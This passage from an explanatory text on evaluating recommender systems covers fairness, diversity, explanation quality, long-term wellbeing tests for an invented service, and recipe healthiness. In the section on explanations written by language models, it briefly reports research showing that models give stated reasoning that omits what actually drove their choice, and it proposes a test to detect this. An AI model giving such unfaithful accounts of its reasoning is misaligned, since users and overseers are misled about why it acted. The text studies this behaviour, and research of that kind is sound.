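| Neural network | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% | 44.7% |
| Matrix factorisation | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% | 45.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% | 49.7% |

Hauck and colleagues favour the nearest-neighbour method, although a neural network scored best in their offline test. People played significantly more of the videos that the nearest-neighbour method recommended. Among the algorithms, it also had the best coverage and relied least on popular videos, though its recommendations were slightly less diverse.

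But random selection beat every alternative on all three public-value metrics, and the list chosen by ARD's editors came last on two of them, which suggests that the metrics don't capture public value. They can help staff choose between algorithms that already make sensible recommendations, but they can't show whether viewers understood the news better or whether a programme deserved its place. Even "diversity" has no common meaning here. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, found that systems in this limited field promoted diversity in very different ways, and they doubt that anyone will agree on a standard definition.

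The BBC relies more on human judgement. Its staff explain in *Recommenders with Values* that they have no established metrics for their public-service values. Editors therefore collect difficult material, such as political, legal and distressing stories, and feed it to a prototype. They score and comment on the resulting recommendations, and data scientists adjust the system until the scores reach a threshold. The BBC releases the recommender only if it then stays above a quality threshold for several consecutive weeks. Once it is live, however, the staff judge its success by the share of recommendations that people click. Editors can use their scores to keep a bad recommender from the public, but the process doesn't examine what a good one does for its audience.

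At a workshop for European media organisations, a large Danish publisher presented a broader scheme, with separate lists of ethical, journalistic, business and technical values. Schjøtt Hansen and Helberger (2023), in *Measuring the success of Recommender Systems for Media*, report that participants wanted to discuss these values and decide which were non-negotiable before choosing a model. Discussing values first makes it harder for an engineer to settle an editorial question by accident when choosing a metric. But editors and managers still speak for readers, and participants disagreed about how much say readers should have.

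### Choices that can reverse the verdict

Two honest evaluators can reach opposite conclusions about the same system, partly because an average can hide a large loss. If a new feed gives 90% of users one more minute of sleep a night and the other 10% eight minutes less, the average user gains 0.1 minutes. Similarly, if 500 of 100,000 recommendations are harmful videos, the exposure rate is 0.5% whether 500 people saw one each or ten people saw 50 each. The Dagstuhl group warns that companies may release a change because it succeeded on average in an A/B test, even though it badly hurt a minority.

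An evaluator who cares about the worst-off also has to say whether that means people who were already doing badly, such as poor sleepers, or people whom the change harms most. Evaluators can identify poor sleepers before the test and report on them separately. They can't identify the people harmed most just by picking those whose sleep worsened most, because some people sleep worse in any month for unrelated reasons. A sensible plan is to name a few groups with a known reason for concern and include enough people from each to detect a loss.

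Measures of mood and life satisfaction can also differ. Mood changes within minutes, so it suits questions about whether a feed upsets people. For life satisfaction, Stray describes a common survey question that asks people how satisfied they are with life as a whole, from 0 to 10, and notes that the answers correlate with how people make major life decisions. But one app will usually have only a small effect on the answer. Someone who learns carpentry from videos may feel frustrated all evening and be glad of the skill a year later, while someone who watches comedy clips instead of seeing friends may enjoy the evening and later regret it. A company that wants to know about both immediate and long-term effects needs to measure mood and life satisfaction.

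The length of a test matters for similar reasons. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive whom Stray quotes, said that the company stopped recommending some lurid tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen. A three-week test would have shown only the drop. Averages over long periods can mislead too. Felfernig and colleagues propose averaging each user's satisfaction over, say, twelve months. A user whose satisfaction falls steadily from 5 to 1 and another whose satisfaction rises steadily from 1 to 5 both average 3, although the first may be about to leave. Felfernig's group suggests giving recent months more weight, but a graph of the monthly figures would show the difference directly.

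Few companies will wait a year before every release. The Dagstuhl group therefore accepts short-term proxies, as long as the company regularly compares them with the long-term goal. For example, Minnow could use next-day regret to make weekly decisions and check twice a year whether changes that reduced regret also improved sleep. If they didn't, it should stop using regret as a proxy for sleep.

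Someone has to decide how much each group's interests count. Suppose feed A scores 0.80 for viewers and 0.40 for creators, and feed B scores 0.70 and 0.60. If viewers get 80% of the weight, A wins by 0.72 to 0.68. If the two groups count equally, B wins by 0.65 to 0.60. A rule that creators must score at least 0.50 eliminates A whatever the weights. Burke and colleagues describe weights and minimum requirements as two ways of combining metrics, and want stakeholders to help set them. They leave open who should make the final decision, and cite research in which practitioners reported having little freedom to consult widely. The product team will usually decide by default, so a plan should at least name the people who chose the weights and thresholds.

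### A one-page plan for an invented service

Minnow is deciding whether to release a new ranking model. It will use the new model for a random half of its users for six months and the old model for the rest. The figures below are invented, and each threshold refers to the difference between the two halves unless the table gives another comparison.

| Goal | Measure | People counted | Time span | Acceptable result |
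| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viewers find videos worth their time | Share answering yes to "Was this video worth your time?" | All viewers, each with equal weight | Weekly for 3 months | Rises by at least 2 percentage points |
| Teenagers sleep no less | Hours asleep on school nights, from a one-week diary | Viewers aged 13 to 17 | Before the test, then in months 1, 3 and 6 | Loses no more than 2 minutes a night |
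| Viewers' lives go no worse | Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | Adults; separately, those who began at 4 or below | Before the test and in month 6 | Falls by no more than 0.1 points in either group |
| New creators can find viewers | Share of completed views that go to creators with under 1,000 followers | All viewers | Monthly for 6 months | Falls by no more than 0.5 percentage points |
| Few teenagers see repeated dangerous stunts | Share who receive more than five flagged stunt videos in a week | Viewers aged 13 to 17 on the new model | Weekly for 6 months | Stays below 1 in 1,000 every week |
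| Residents can live in peace | Share reporting disruption from filming in the past month | Residents of ten popular filming spots and ten similar places | Before release and 6 months after | Rises by no more than 5 points more than in the similar places |
| Minnow keeps its users | Retention after 90 days | All viewers | 90 days | Falls by no more than 1 percentage point |

The residents' row needs a different comparison because both halves of Minnow's users are on the same streets. A crowd at a scenic bridge affects the neighbours whichever version of the app sent people there.

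The limits on losses should also state how large a loss the data must rule out, because "no significant loss of sleep" could just mean that too few teenagers filled in the diary. Minnow should release the model only if the data rule out a loss of more than two minutes. If average sleep varies between teenagers with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, a model that does no harm has a 90% chance of passing with about 19,000 completed diaries in each half. For life satisfaction, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same chance requires about 8,400 answers in each half, and as many again from the low scorers. If Minnow can't recruit that many people, it should say so before the test and either find a more precise measure or accept a looser limit.

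Minnow will also keep surveying people who delete the app, since they may include the people the new model harmed most. A panel of viewers, parents, creators and sleep researchers will approve the thresholds before the test, and the product team can't change them afterwards. Minnow will check the sleep results after one month and stop the test early only if they show a loss of more than ten minutes.

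The panel also decides in advance what to do with mixed results. The new model must stay within every limit on losses that Minnow can check during the test, so a large rise in "worth your time" answers can't compensate for lost sleep. If the diaries suggest a one-minute loss of sleep, but are consistent with anything from a four-minute loss to a two-minute gain, the result is undecided. Minnow then keeps the old model for most users and collects more diaries.

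## Measuring fairness, diversity and the quality of explanations

Minnow, the invented video service, needs about 38,000 sleep diaries and six months to find out whether its new model reduces teenagers' sleep. An evaluator can judge some other qualities of a recommender in an afternoon by examining its output, including whose videos appear, how varied the lists are, and what reasons the service gives for its recommendations. Researchers call scores for these qualities beyond-accuracy metrics. A company can calculate most of them before releasing a new model to users.

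### Fairness to users

Fairness to users usually means that recommendations work about equally well for everyone. In *Not Just Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues (2024) give the example of a child who searches for "Sven movie", hoping to find *Frozen*. A search engine trained mostly on adults' behaviour may treat "Sven" as a misspelling and offer *Se7en*, a gruesome thriller.

To look for this kind of problem, an evaluator calculates an accuracy metric such as NDCG for each user and compares the averages of different groups. Suppose adults average 0.60 and children 0.30. If the evaluator scores fairness by the difference, the company can get a perfect score by making the adults' results as bad as the children's. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore prefer to add the logarithms of the group averages. That sum starts at −1.71. It rises to −1.43 if the company improves the children's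 average to 0.40, and falls to −2.41 if it cuts the adults' average to 0.30. They think this suits user fairness because one user can get a better list without making anyone else's worse.

Not everyone accepts equality as the goal. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2026), a doctoral thesis that examines more than 29 fairness measures, cites an argument that people who pay for a service should get better recommendations than people who use it for free.

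### Fairness to providers

Providers compete for attention because a list has only one top place. Their share of that attention is called exposure. A common estimate uses the discount from NDCG, which gives an item at a given rank an exposure of 1 / log₂(1 + rank).

For example, a system might rank four job applicants whom employers consider equally relevant, and put the two from group A above the two from group B. The weights for the four ranks are 1.000, 0.631, 0.500 and 0.431, which add up to 2.562. Group A gets 1.631 of this, or about 64%, and group B gets 36%. The system has to break ties somehow, but if it always breaks them the same way, one group gets nearly twice the exposure of the other even though their applicants are equally relevant.

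Three definitions of fairness to groups of providers are in common use:

- **Equal exposure:** the average exposure per item is the same in each group.
- **Exposure in proportion to merit:** average exposure divided by average relevance is the same in each group.
- **Equal recall:** of all the cases in which a user likes an item from a group, the system recommends the item to that user equally often for each group.

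Both exposure rules require a 50/50 split in the example, and no fixed order achieves one. Even putting group A at ranks 1 and 4 gives it 56%. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) solves this by varying the order between visits. An optimiser chooses each applicant's probability of appearing at each rank, making the lists as relevant to employers as the fairness rule allows. The software then converts these probabilities into a few ordinary rankings and shows each one with the right frequency. In the example, group A could come first on half of the visits.

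The two exposure rules give different results when the groups differ in average relevance. If group A's average relevance is 0.9 and group B's is 0.6, equal exposure still requires a 50/50 split, but exposure in proportion to merit requires 60/40. To meet the merit rule, the system would put group A on top in about 87% of visits.

Ranking by relevance can turn a small difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure. Singh and Joachims imagine three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking by relevance puts all the men first. By the formula above, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less (the paper's text says 30%), although the women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower. In a version of this example, equalising exposure lowered the quality of the list, as measured by discounted cumulative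 gain, by only 0.4%. But equal exposure ignores relevance, so the women would still get about every second place if hardly any employer wanted them.

Measures of merit can also be biased. Singh and Joachims point out that the women's scores could be 0.03 lower because 3% of employers are biased against women, and a rule that rewards merit would then pass the bias on. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that some measures take a relevance score at face value as merit while others deliberately leave merit out. Because this choice depends, as the survey notes, on one's view of equal opportunity, data cannot settle it.

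Exposure does little for an item if the people who see it are unlikely to like it. Suppose a service shows two songs 1,000 times each, one to listeners with a 40% chance of liking it and the other to listeners with a 5% chance. The songs have equal exposure, but the first can expect 400 likes and the second 50. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) proves that giving items exposure in proportion to their merit can still leave large amounts of "envy", meaning that an item would do better with the ranking positions the system gave to another item.

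### Equal recall

Zhu, Wang and Caverlee (2021), in *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning*, proposed the equal-recall measure because it takes account of which items each user likes. Suppose there are eight cases of a user liking an item from group A and four of a user liking an item from group B. A system that recommends the item in four of the eight cases and two of the four has a recall of one half for both groups, although group A gets twice as many successful recommendations. Zhu and colleagues score fairness across any number of groups by dividing the standard deviation of the groups' recalls by their mean, so a score of zero is perfectly fair by this measure.

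They tested Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a widely used algorithm, on film ratings, Amazon purchases and other data. The table shows some results for lists of 15 items. The middle column gives the chance that the system recommends an item from the group to a user, whether or not the user would like it.

| Group | Chance of being recommended | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science-fiction films | 1.95% | 22.9% |
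| Horror films | 0.53% | 14.0% |
| Groceries | 0.87% | 9.3% |
| Pet products | 0.50% | 10.2% |
| Tools | 0.25% | 1.5% |

Groceries are more likely to be recommended than pet products, but pet products have higher recall, so which group the system favours depends on the measure. Zhu and colleagues recommend equalising the chance of recommendation when the items are political news or people, such as job candidates. For films and songs they recommend equal recall, because people who like horror should be able to find it but others don't need to see more of it. Their modified algorithm reduced unfairness by 67% on average across the two measures, while an accuracy score fell by 4%.

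But equal recall counts only the likes in the log, so a new system loses little by leaving out films that the old one rarely showed.

### How a fairness score can mislead

Many fairness measures use the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average absolute difference between all pairs of values, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person out of many has everything.

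In one of Rampisela's experiments, a group of 11 users had an average NDCG of 0.546 and a group of 901 averaged 0.471. The Gini index for these two averages is 0.037, which looks very fair. Across the 912 individuals it was 0.446, because some people in each group got excellent recommendations and others got useless ones. Averaging hid these differences across eight recommenders and three datasets, however Rampisela grouped the users. No group measure consistently agreed with any individual measure about which system was fairest, so an evaluator who cares about both has to calculate both.

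Some measures may also be unable to reach the ends of their scale. Suppose ten users each receive three recommendations from a catalogue of 100 songs. There are only 30 places, so even the fairest system must leave out 70 songs, which gives a Gini index of 0.70. This is the best possible score, although it looks very unfair on a scale from 0 to 1. The least fair system recommends the same three songs to everyone and scores 0.97. Rampisela's correction rescales such measures so that the fairest possible output scores 0 and the least fair scores 1. On the corrected scale, a Gini index of 0.85 becomes 0.56.

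Different measures can also give scores in very different parts of the same scale. Rampisela describes two that both run from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair). For the same set of systems, one gave scores between 0 and 0.04 and the other between 0.6 and 1. A company could describe its recommender as almost perfectly fair or badly unfair just by choosing which score to publish. Comparing several systems on one measure is safer than relying heavily on a single score.

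Some measures combine fairness and relevance in a single number, but Rampisela found that several of these barely respond to changes in either. The thesis proposes a different method, in which a program uses the test data to build the most relevant lists possible, then makes them fairer step by step until exposure is as even as it can be. The results form a curve of the best available compromises between fairness and relevance. The evaluator explicitly chooses a point on the curve, such as the middle, and measures how far each real system is from it.

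### Variety in a list and across a catalogue

Intra-list diversity is the average distance between two items in a list. For a list of n items:

Intra-list diversity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × the sum of the distances between all pairs

The diversity of a list can be measured as the average distance between all pairs of items in it. For news, the distance might be 0 if two stories share a topic and 1 if they don't. A list with three stories about politics and one about sport has six pairs, of which three differ in topic, so its diversity is 0.50. With two stories on each topic, four pairs differ and the diversity is 0.67. Vrijenhoek (2026), in *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, notes that the formula doesn't specify what makes two items different or how much difference is enough. It also doesn't account for what the reader saw yesterday or what else the newsroom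 published.

A music service with 10,000 songs could give all its listeners the same ten very different songs. Every list would have high intra-list diversity, but catalogue coverage, the share of items that at least one user receives, would be 0.1%. Coverage also counts an item recommended once the same as an item recommended a million times. If a service with 100 songs recommends one of them 9,901 times and the rest once each, its coverage is 100%. The Gini index of the recommendations is 0.98, which reflects this concentration much better.

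Calibration is a different goal: a list should reflect the mix of a person's interests. Evaluators often measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each category, they multiply its share of the person's history by the natural logarithm of that share divided by the category's share of the list, and add up the results. If a listener's history is 70% jazz and 30% folk, and the list is 90% jazz and 10% folk, then:

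KL = 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 0.15

A perfect match scores 0. The order matters, because swapping the history and the list gives 0.12. If the list had no folk, the formula would divide by zero and the score would be infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest this divergence for teams that want to train a system on the same measure they use to evaluate it.

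Calibration and diversity can pull in opposite directions. For someone who has only ever played jazz, a perfectly calibrated list contains nothing else.

### News diversity and rival theories of democracy

Choosing a recommendation algorithm for news can amount to making an unintended editorial decision. When Vrijenhoek trained standard recommenders on a public dataset from Microsoft News, one favoured sport, while another put an article about food or recipes in the top three almost every time. An editor can't use intra-list diversity to judge which of these is worse.

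A team from computer science, communication science and media law proposed five more specific measures in *Recommenders with a mission* (2020). In *RADio* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues redefined them using a common formula. Software first labels each article with properties such as its topic, its emotional tone and the people it mentions. The evaluator then calculates how a property is distributed in a reader's list, giving more weight to articles near the top, and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare this with another distribution. Calibration compares the list with the reader's own history, and fragmentation compares it with other readers' lists. The other three measures compare it with the available articles. Activation covers emotional tone, representation covers viewpoints, and alternative voices covers whether the people who express those viewpoints belong to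 a minority.

Whether a score is good depends on the purpose of news. Vrijenhoek and colleagues use four models of democracy described by the legal scholar Natali Helberger. In the liberal model, readers know best what they need. In the participatory model, news should give citizens a common picture of important events. In the deliberative model, it should support calm debate between viewpoints on equal terms, and in the critical model, it should challenge the powerful and amplify people who otherwise go unheard. The table shows the targets for each model, where "high" means a large divergence and a dash means no target.

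| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration of topics | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration of complexity | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflects supply | Equal | Inverse of supply |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

Suppose 60% of a newspaper's articles on a new tax express the government's view, 30% the main opposition's and 10% a small party's. A participatory recommender would keep those proportions. A deliberative one would give each view a third. A critical one would invert them, to about 11%, 22% and 67%. The same list can therefore succeed under one model and fail under another. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of model to the news organisation and don't offer the measures as thresholds.

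*D-RDW* (2025), which presents a news recommender designed for diversity, likewise sets target values for its scores instead of treating higher scores as better.

The names of the measures still need checking against what researchers compute. In *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), for instance, "alternative voices" measures how far the framing of the recommended articles differs from the framing of what the reader has already read. This difference may be worth knowing, but a list could score highly without quoting anyone from a minority. Errors in the automatic labels are another problem, since labeling sarcasm as enthusiasm will distort the activation score.

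### Do fairer lists stay fairer?

All these measures describe the recommendations at one moment. Users' responses then become training data, so the effect of a correction could fade or grow over time. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, studied this by simulating eight algorithms on four datasets of films, music and product reviews.

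In each round, the program retrains the algorithm and gives every simulated user 30 recommendations. The user picks one at random, with equal probability, and gives it a rating of around four stars. The program adds these ratings to the data before the next round. The results cover 50 rounds, averaged over five repetitions.

The researchers tried two corrections that reorder a finished list. One, called xQuAD, moves less popular items up. The other calibrates the list so that its mix of popular and obscure items resembles the mix in the user's history. A weight between 0.2 and 0.8 sets the strength of the correction.

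Without a correction, every algorithm concentrated its recommendations on fewer items over the rounds, except for a neural model on the smallest film dataset. In data from the review website Epinions, an average item gained about one rating per round, but the popularity of the recommended items rose much faster.

The corrections lasted on the larger film dataset, though only weights of 0.6 or 0.8 made a notable difference. On Epinions, where each user has rated a tiny fraction of the items, the corrections sometimes achieved little. Holzleitner and colleagues also applied Zhu's equal-recall measure to popular and unpopular items. The best results on both datasets came from xQuAD combined with Mult-VAE, a neural model with medium to high accuracy. The algorithm that Zhu's team tested became less fair over time on Epinions, and correcting it had limited effect.

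These results depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions about choice, so they may not fully carry over to real listeners. Every item on a simulated list has a 1 in 30 chance of being picked, and users nearly always like what they pick. If xQuAD puts an unknown singer on 3,000 lists, the singer gets about 100 listeners and good ratings from them, and the next round of training includes these choices and ratings. Real people may skip the unfamiliar name or dislike the song, and then the correction would have much less effect on later training.

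After 50 rounds, simulated choices would make up about 34% of the larger film dataset, where users start with an average of 96 ratings each. They would make up about 59% of the Epinions data, where the starting average is 35, and 84% of the Amazon music data, where it is 10. Because the researchers draw their test data at random from the whole dataset, including the simulated choices, a rise in accuracy partly reflects an algorithm's ability to predict random picks from its own lists.

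So the simulation shows that retraining doesn't automatically undo a correction, but it is much weaker evidence that a new artist would keep an audience. The researchers acknowledge that they don't model individual behaviour. They also cite a less encouraging earlier simulation of suggested connections on professional networks, in which fairness corrections helped overall but minority groups remained at a disadvantage in the long run.

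### What an explanation is for

Many services attach a reason to a recommendation, such as "because you watched *Casablanca*". Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff's *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2007) lists seven aims such a reason can serve. The last column of the table gives a possible test for each.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | A possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
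| Transparency | Show how the system chose | Ask users to predict how a change in their history would alter the list |
| Scrutability | Let users correct the system | See whether users can get rid of an unwanted interest |
| Trust | Increase confidence in the system | Ask users before and after several weeks of use |
| Effectiveness | Help users choose well | Compare ratings before and after trying the item |
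| Persuasiveness | Get users to try or buy | Compare purchases with and without the explanation |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | Time their decisions |
| Satisfaction | Make the service more pleasant | Ask users how much they like the explanations |

An evaluator has to state which aim of an explanation a test measures, because the aims conflict. "Guests like you loved this hotel" may sell a lot of rooms in a noisy hotel. The explanation would then be persuasive but not effective at helping guests choose well, and an A/B test that counts bookings would measure only its persuasiveness.

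Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney designed a test to distinguish explanations that help people judge a book accurately from those that merely promote it, in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005). Participants saw an explanation for a recommended book, with the title and author hidden, and rated how much they expected to like it. They then found out what the book was and rated it again. A good explanation should lead to the same rating both times. The table applies the test to three invented explanations of four books, for which the reader's second ratings are 5, 3, 4 and 2.

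| Explanation | Ratings before | Average error | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Readers like you loved it" | 5, 5, 5, 5 | +1.5 | Oversells the weaker books |
| A list of themes | 5, 3, 3, 2 | −0.25 | Very little |
| A vague blurb | 3, 5, 2, 4 | 0 | Wrong by two stars every time |

The vague blurb's errors average zero, so Bilgic and Mooney also measured how much the errors varied and whether the two sets of ratings were correlated. In their study, an explanation showing the ratings that similar readers had given a book led people to overestimate it. Five years earlier, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl had found that this type of explanation was among the best at persuading people to see a film. Explanations based on keywords, or on the user's own earlier ratings, gave people a more accurate idea of the books.

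Participants read each book's Amazon page instead of the book, so their second rating was still a prediction. Unless the researchers have every participant try every book, the test also misses people who would have loved a book but never opened it because the explanation discouraged them.

Satisfaction can mislead in the same way as sales. In later experiments with films and cameras, published in 2012, Tintarev and Masthoff tailored explanations to the features each participant cared about. Contrary to their expectations, this made participants' judgements of the items worse, although participants sometimes liked the tailored explanations better.

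### Is it the real reason?

An explanation can help someone choose well and still be untrue. "Because you watched three cookery videos" is a claim about what caused a recommendation, and an evaluator with access to the model can test it. For a recommended video about bread, the evaluator can delete the three cookery videos from the user's history and run the model again. If the bread video drops from second place to fortieth, and deleting three random videos instead hardly moves it, the explanation is probably right. The evaluator can also keep only the three cookery videos and delete the rest of the history. If the bread video still ranks near the top, those three were enough to produce the recommendation.

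If the video stays in second place after the cookery videos are deleted, the result is harder to interpret. The cookery videos may have been irrelevant, or the user may also have watched a dozen baking videos that would have produced the same ranking on their own. Deleting items in groups helps to separate these cases. In 2020, Azin Ghazimatin and colleagues extended this approach with PRINCE, a method that searches for the smallest set of a user's own actions whose removal would change the top recommendation and presents that set as the explanation.

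Deletion tests cover only the inputs the evaluator thinks of. Burke and colleagues found a statement near the bottom of a Spotify page that the cost of content, or whether the company can make money from it, may influence recommendations in some cases. The explanation "Because you like folk" could pass a deletion test and still leave out why one folk song was ranked above another. To detect this omission, the evaluator would have to change the commercial inputs too, which outsiders can rarely do, even where the law requires platforms to disclose their main ranking criteria.

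### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent, personal reason for any recommendation, and people tend to like the results. In *LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Sebastian Lubos and colleagues (2024) found that participants rated such explanations more highly than simpler ones. In *Leveraging ChatGPT for Automated Human-centered Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Ítallo Silva and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT choose films and explain its choices. Personalised explanations were more effective than generic ones when the participant didn't know the film. Both studies tested models that are now old and relied mainly on participants' opinions of the explanations.

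Those opinions don't show whether the reasons are true. In many designs, one model picks the item and a language model then explains the choice using only the item's description and the user's history, without access to the calculation behind it. The language model will produce a plausible explanation even if the item was picked at random. An easy check is to give it random recommendations to explain and see whether users can tell the difference.

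A language model that makes the recommendation itself may also give inaccurate reasons for it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed this with multiple-choice questions. When the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A), the models chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. An evaluator could run a similar test on recommendations by moving a film to the top of the list of candidates. If the model recommends the film only after the move and cites its photography as the reason, the explanation leaves out the effect of the film's position.

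Researchers have also begun to use language models to judge explanations, because user studies are slow. Xiaoyu Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the models' judgements with ratings from real users in *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Recommendation Explanations*, and found that GPT-4 could do about as well as human annotators, given suitable prompts. This makes it faster to estimate whether users will like an explanation, but it doesn't replace the deletion test or Bilgic and Mooney's second rating.

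A list of recommendations can be fair, varied and honestly explained without being good for the person who gets it. Suppose Minnow recommends ten dieting videos to a 15-year-old. Half come from new creators, who get their full share of exposure. The videos include recipes, exercise and interviews in the same proportions as in her history, and the explanation, "because you watched four videos about losing weight", passes every deletion test. None of these calculations uses information about what she eats, so the scores would be the same if the videos led her to skip meals.

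## Measuring effects on physical health

An evaluator who wants to know how recipes, exercise tips or dieting videos affect people's bodies can take measurements at four points. The easiest is the recommended item, because software can score a recipe without involving any users. The others are what the person chose, what they went on to do, and a health outcome such as weight, blood glucose or sleep. The later measurements matter more but cost more to collect. Here is what can go wrong at each point on a recipe site:

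| Measurement | Example | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended item | Nutrition score of the suggested dinners | The score misses something important, or users ignore the suggestions |
| Choice | Which recipe a person saves | They never cook it |
| Behaviour | What they eat in a week | They misremember it, or eat more at other meals |
| Health outcome | Their weight after six months | Illness, stress or the season changes it too |

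Effects also tend to shrink between the recommendation and the health outcome. Suppose the site starts suggesting dinners with 300 fewer kilocalories (kcal). Users pick a suggested dinner on two evenings in ten but cook it on only one of those two, so they save an average of 30 kcal a day. If they eat a third of that back as snacks, the saving falls to 20 kcal a day. Over 26 weeks they save 3,640 kcal, or 0.47 kg of body weight by the common rule of 7,700 kcal per kilogram, which exaggerates the loss because lighter bodies burn less energy. If people's weight changes over six months have a standard deviation of 5 kg, a trial would need about 2,400 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a 0.47 kg difference.

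### How to score a recipe

Researchers often judge how healthy recommended recipes are using one of two nutrition scores. The first comes from the "traffic light" labels of the UK's Food Standards Agency (FSA), which mark a food green, amber or red for each of fat, saturated fat, sugars and salt. Researchers give one point for green, two for amber and three for red, so the total runs from 4 (healthiest) to 12. The table shows how a plain salmon fillet scores under the limits in the FSA's *Front of pack nutritional signpost labelling technical guidance* (2007). All amounts are per 100 g.

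| Nutrient | Green up to | Red above | Salmon | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fat | 3 g | 20 g | 13 g | 2 |
| Saturated fat | 1.5 g | 5 g | 3 g | 2 |
| Sugars | 5 g | 15 g | 0 g | 1 |
| Salt | 0.3 g | 1.5 g | 0.15 g | 1 |

The salmon scores 6, which is fairly healthy. The guidance also sets limits for a whole portion. A lasagne with 8 g of fat per 100 g would be amber, but a 400 g serving contains 32 g, which is over the 21 g limit, so it is red.

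The second score uses guidelines from the World Health Organization (WHO). A recipe gets one point for each of seven ranges it meets, so 7 is the healthiest score. *Estimating the Healthiness of Internet Recipes* (Trattner, Elsweiler and Howard, 2017) lists the ranges, most of which are for the share of energy that comes from a nutrient. For example, the same salmon has about 200 kcal per 100 g, and its 20 g of protein supply 80 kcal, or 40%.

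| WHO range | Salmon | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protein: 10–15% of energy | 40% | 0 |
| Carbohydrate: 55–75% of energy | 0% | 0 |
| Sugar: under 10% of energy | 0% | 1 |
| Fat: 15–30% of energy | 59% | 0 |
| Saturated fat: under 10% of energy | 14% | 0 |
| Fibre: over 3 g per megajoule | 0 g | 0 |
| Sodium: under 0.2 g per megajoule | 0.07 g | 1 |

By this measure the salmon scores only 2 out of 7. But the WHO set its ranges for a whole day's food, and someone who also eats porridge, rice and vegetables that day might meet most of them. The FSA score also has limits. It ignores fibre and vitamins, so diet cola gets the best possible score of 4.

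To score a whole meal, researchers have to combine the scores of its dishes. *MealRec+* (2024), a dataset for recommending meals, averages the scores of the courses. A salad scoring 4 and a pudding scoring 12 therefore average 8, however much of each the diner eats. According to the survey *Advancing Sustainability via Recommender Systems* (2024), there is still no unified standard for measuring how healthy a recipe is, and some researchers use Nutri-Score, a five-colour label, instead.

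### Online recipes and the software that ranks them

Trattner and Elsweiler (2017), in *Investigating the Healthiness of Internet-Sourced Recipes*, applied both scores to 58,263 recipes from Allrecipes.com. Only 4% were green for all four nutrients, and 79 met all seven WHO ranges. In their study with Howard, main meals from the site met an average of 1.76 WHO ranges, compared with 2.37 for 100 supermarket ready meals.

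Trattner and Elsweiler conclude that users tend to interact most with the least healthy recipes, but the correlations supporting this are weak. Among recipes with at least 100 ratings, the less healthy ones had slightly higher average ratings (a correlation of 0.18) and barely more ratings (0.06).

They then tested eight standard algorithms offline, with each recommending five recipes to each of 4,791 users. All eight recommended recipes with worse average FSA scores than the recipes the users had rated. The most accurate algorithm's recommendations averaged 9.11, about half a point worse than the rated recipes, while randomly picked recipes averaged 8.49.

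As a simple correction, they multiplied each recipe's predicted appeal by 13 minus its FSA score. For example, a burger with a predicted appeal of 0.9 and an FSA score of 11 gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A lentil soup with an appeal of 0.5 and a score of 5 gets 0.5 × 8 = 4.0, so it ranks higher. The correction improved the most accurate algorithm's average FSA score from 9.11 to 7.32. The algorithm's NDCG fell by 19%, but it was still more accurate than an uncorrected list of the most popular recipes.

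A recommender can also balance meals over a whole day, for example by following a light lunch with a rich dinner. Trattner and Elsweiler tried every combination of the site's breakfasts, lunches and dinners, and found about 141 million daily plans with at least 1,600 kcal. Of these, 1,358, or about one in 100,000, met all seven WHO ranges, although only four of the individual recipes did. They did not consider anyone's tastes in the search.

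These recipes date from 2015 or earlier. *Pandemic Recipes* (2025) notes that researchers have published little on online recipes for home cooks. The offline test also can't show whether anyone would cook the lentil soup.

### Do healthier lists change what people eat?

Promoting healthier food can change what people choose on a screen. In *Nudging Healthy Choices in Food Search Through Visual Attractiveness* (2021), 239 people searched for dishes such as burgers and curries and picked the recipes they liked most. They tended to choose healthier recipes when these came first or had attractive photographs, and were no less satisfied. Dimitrios Koutoukidis and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in an experimental online supermarket with 1,088 British adults. Listing products with less saturated fat first cut the share of the basket's energy from saturated fat by 5 percentage points, and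 suggesting healthier swaps cut it by 2 points. The participants did not pay for the food they chose or eat it.

Results with real orders have been less encouraging. Rebecca Wyse and colleagues (2019) placed fruit and vegetable snacks first and last on the online lunch menus of some Australian primary schools. Pupils there were not significantly more likely to order these snacks than pupils at schools with the usual menu. The trial covered only six schools, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

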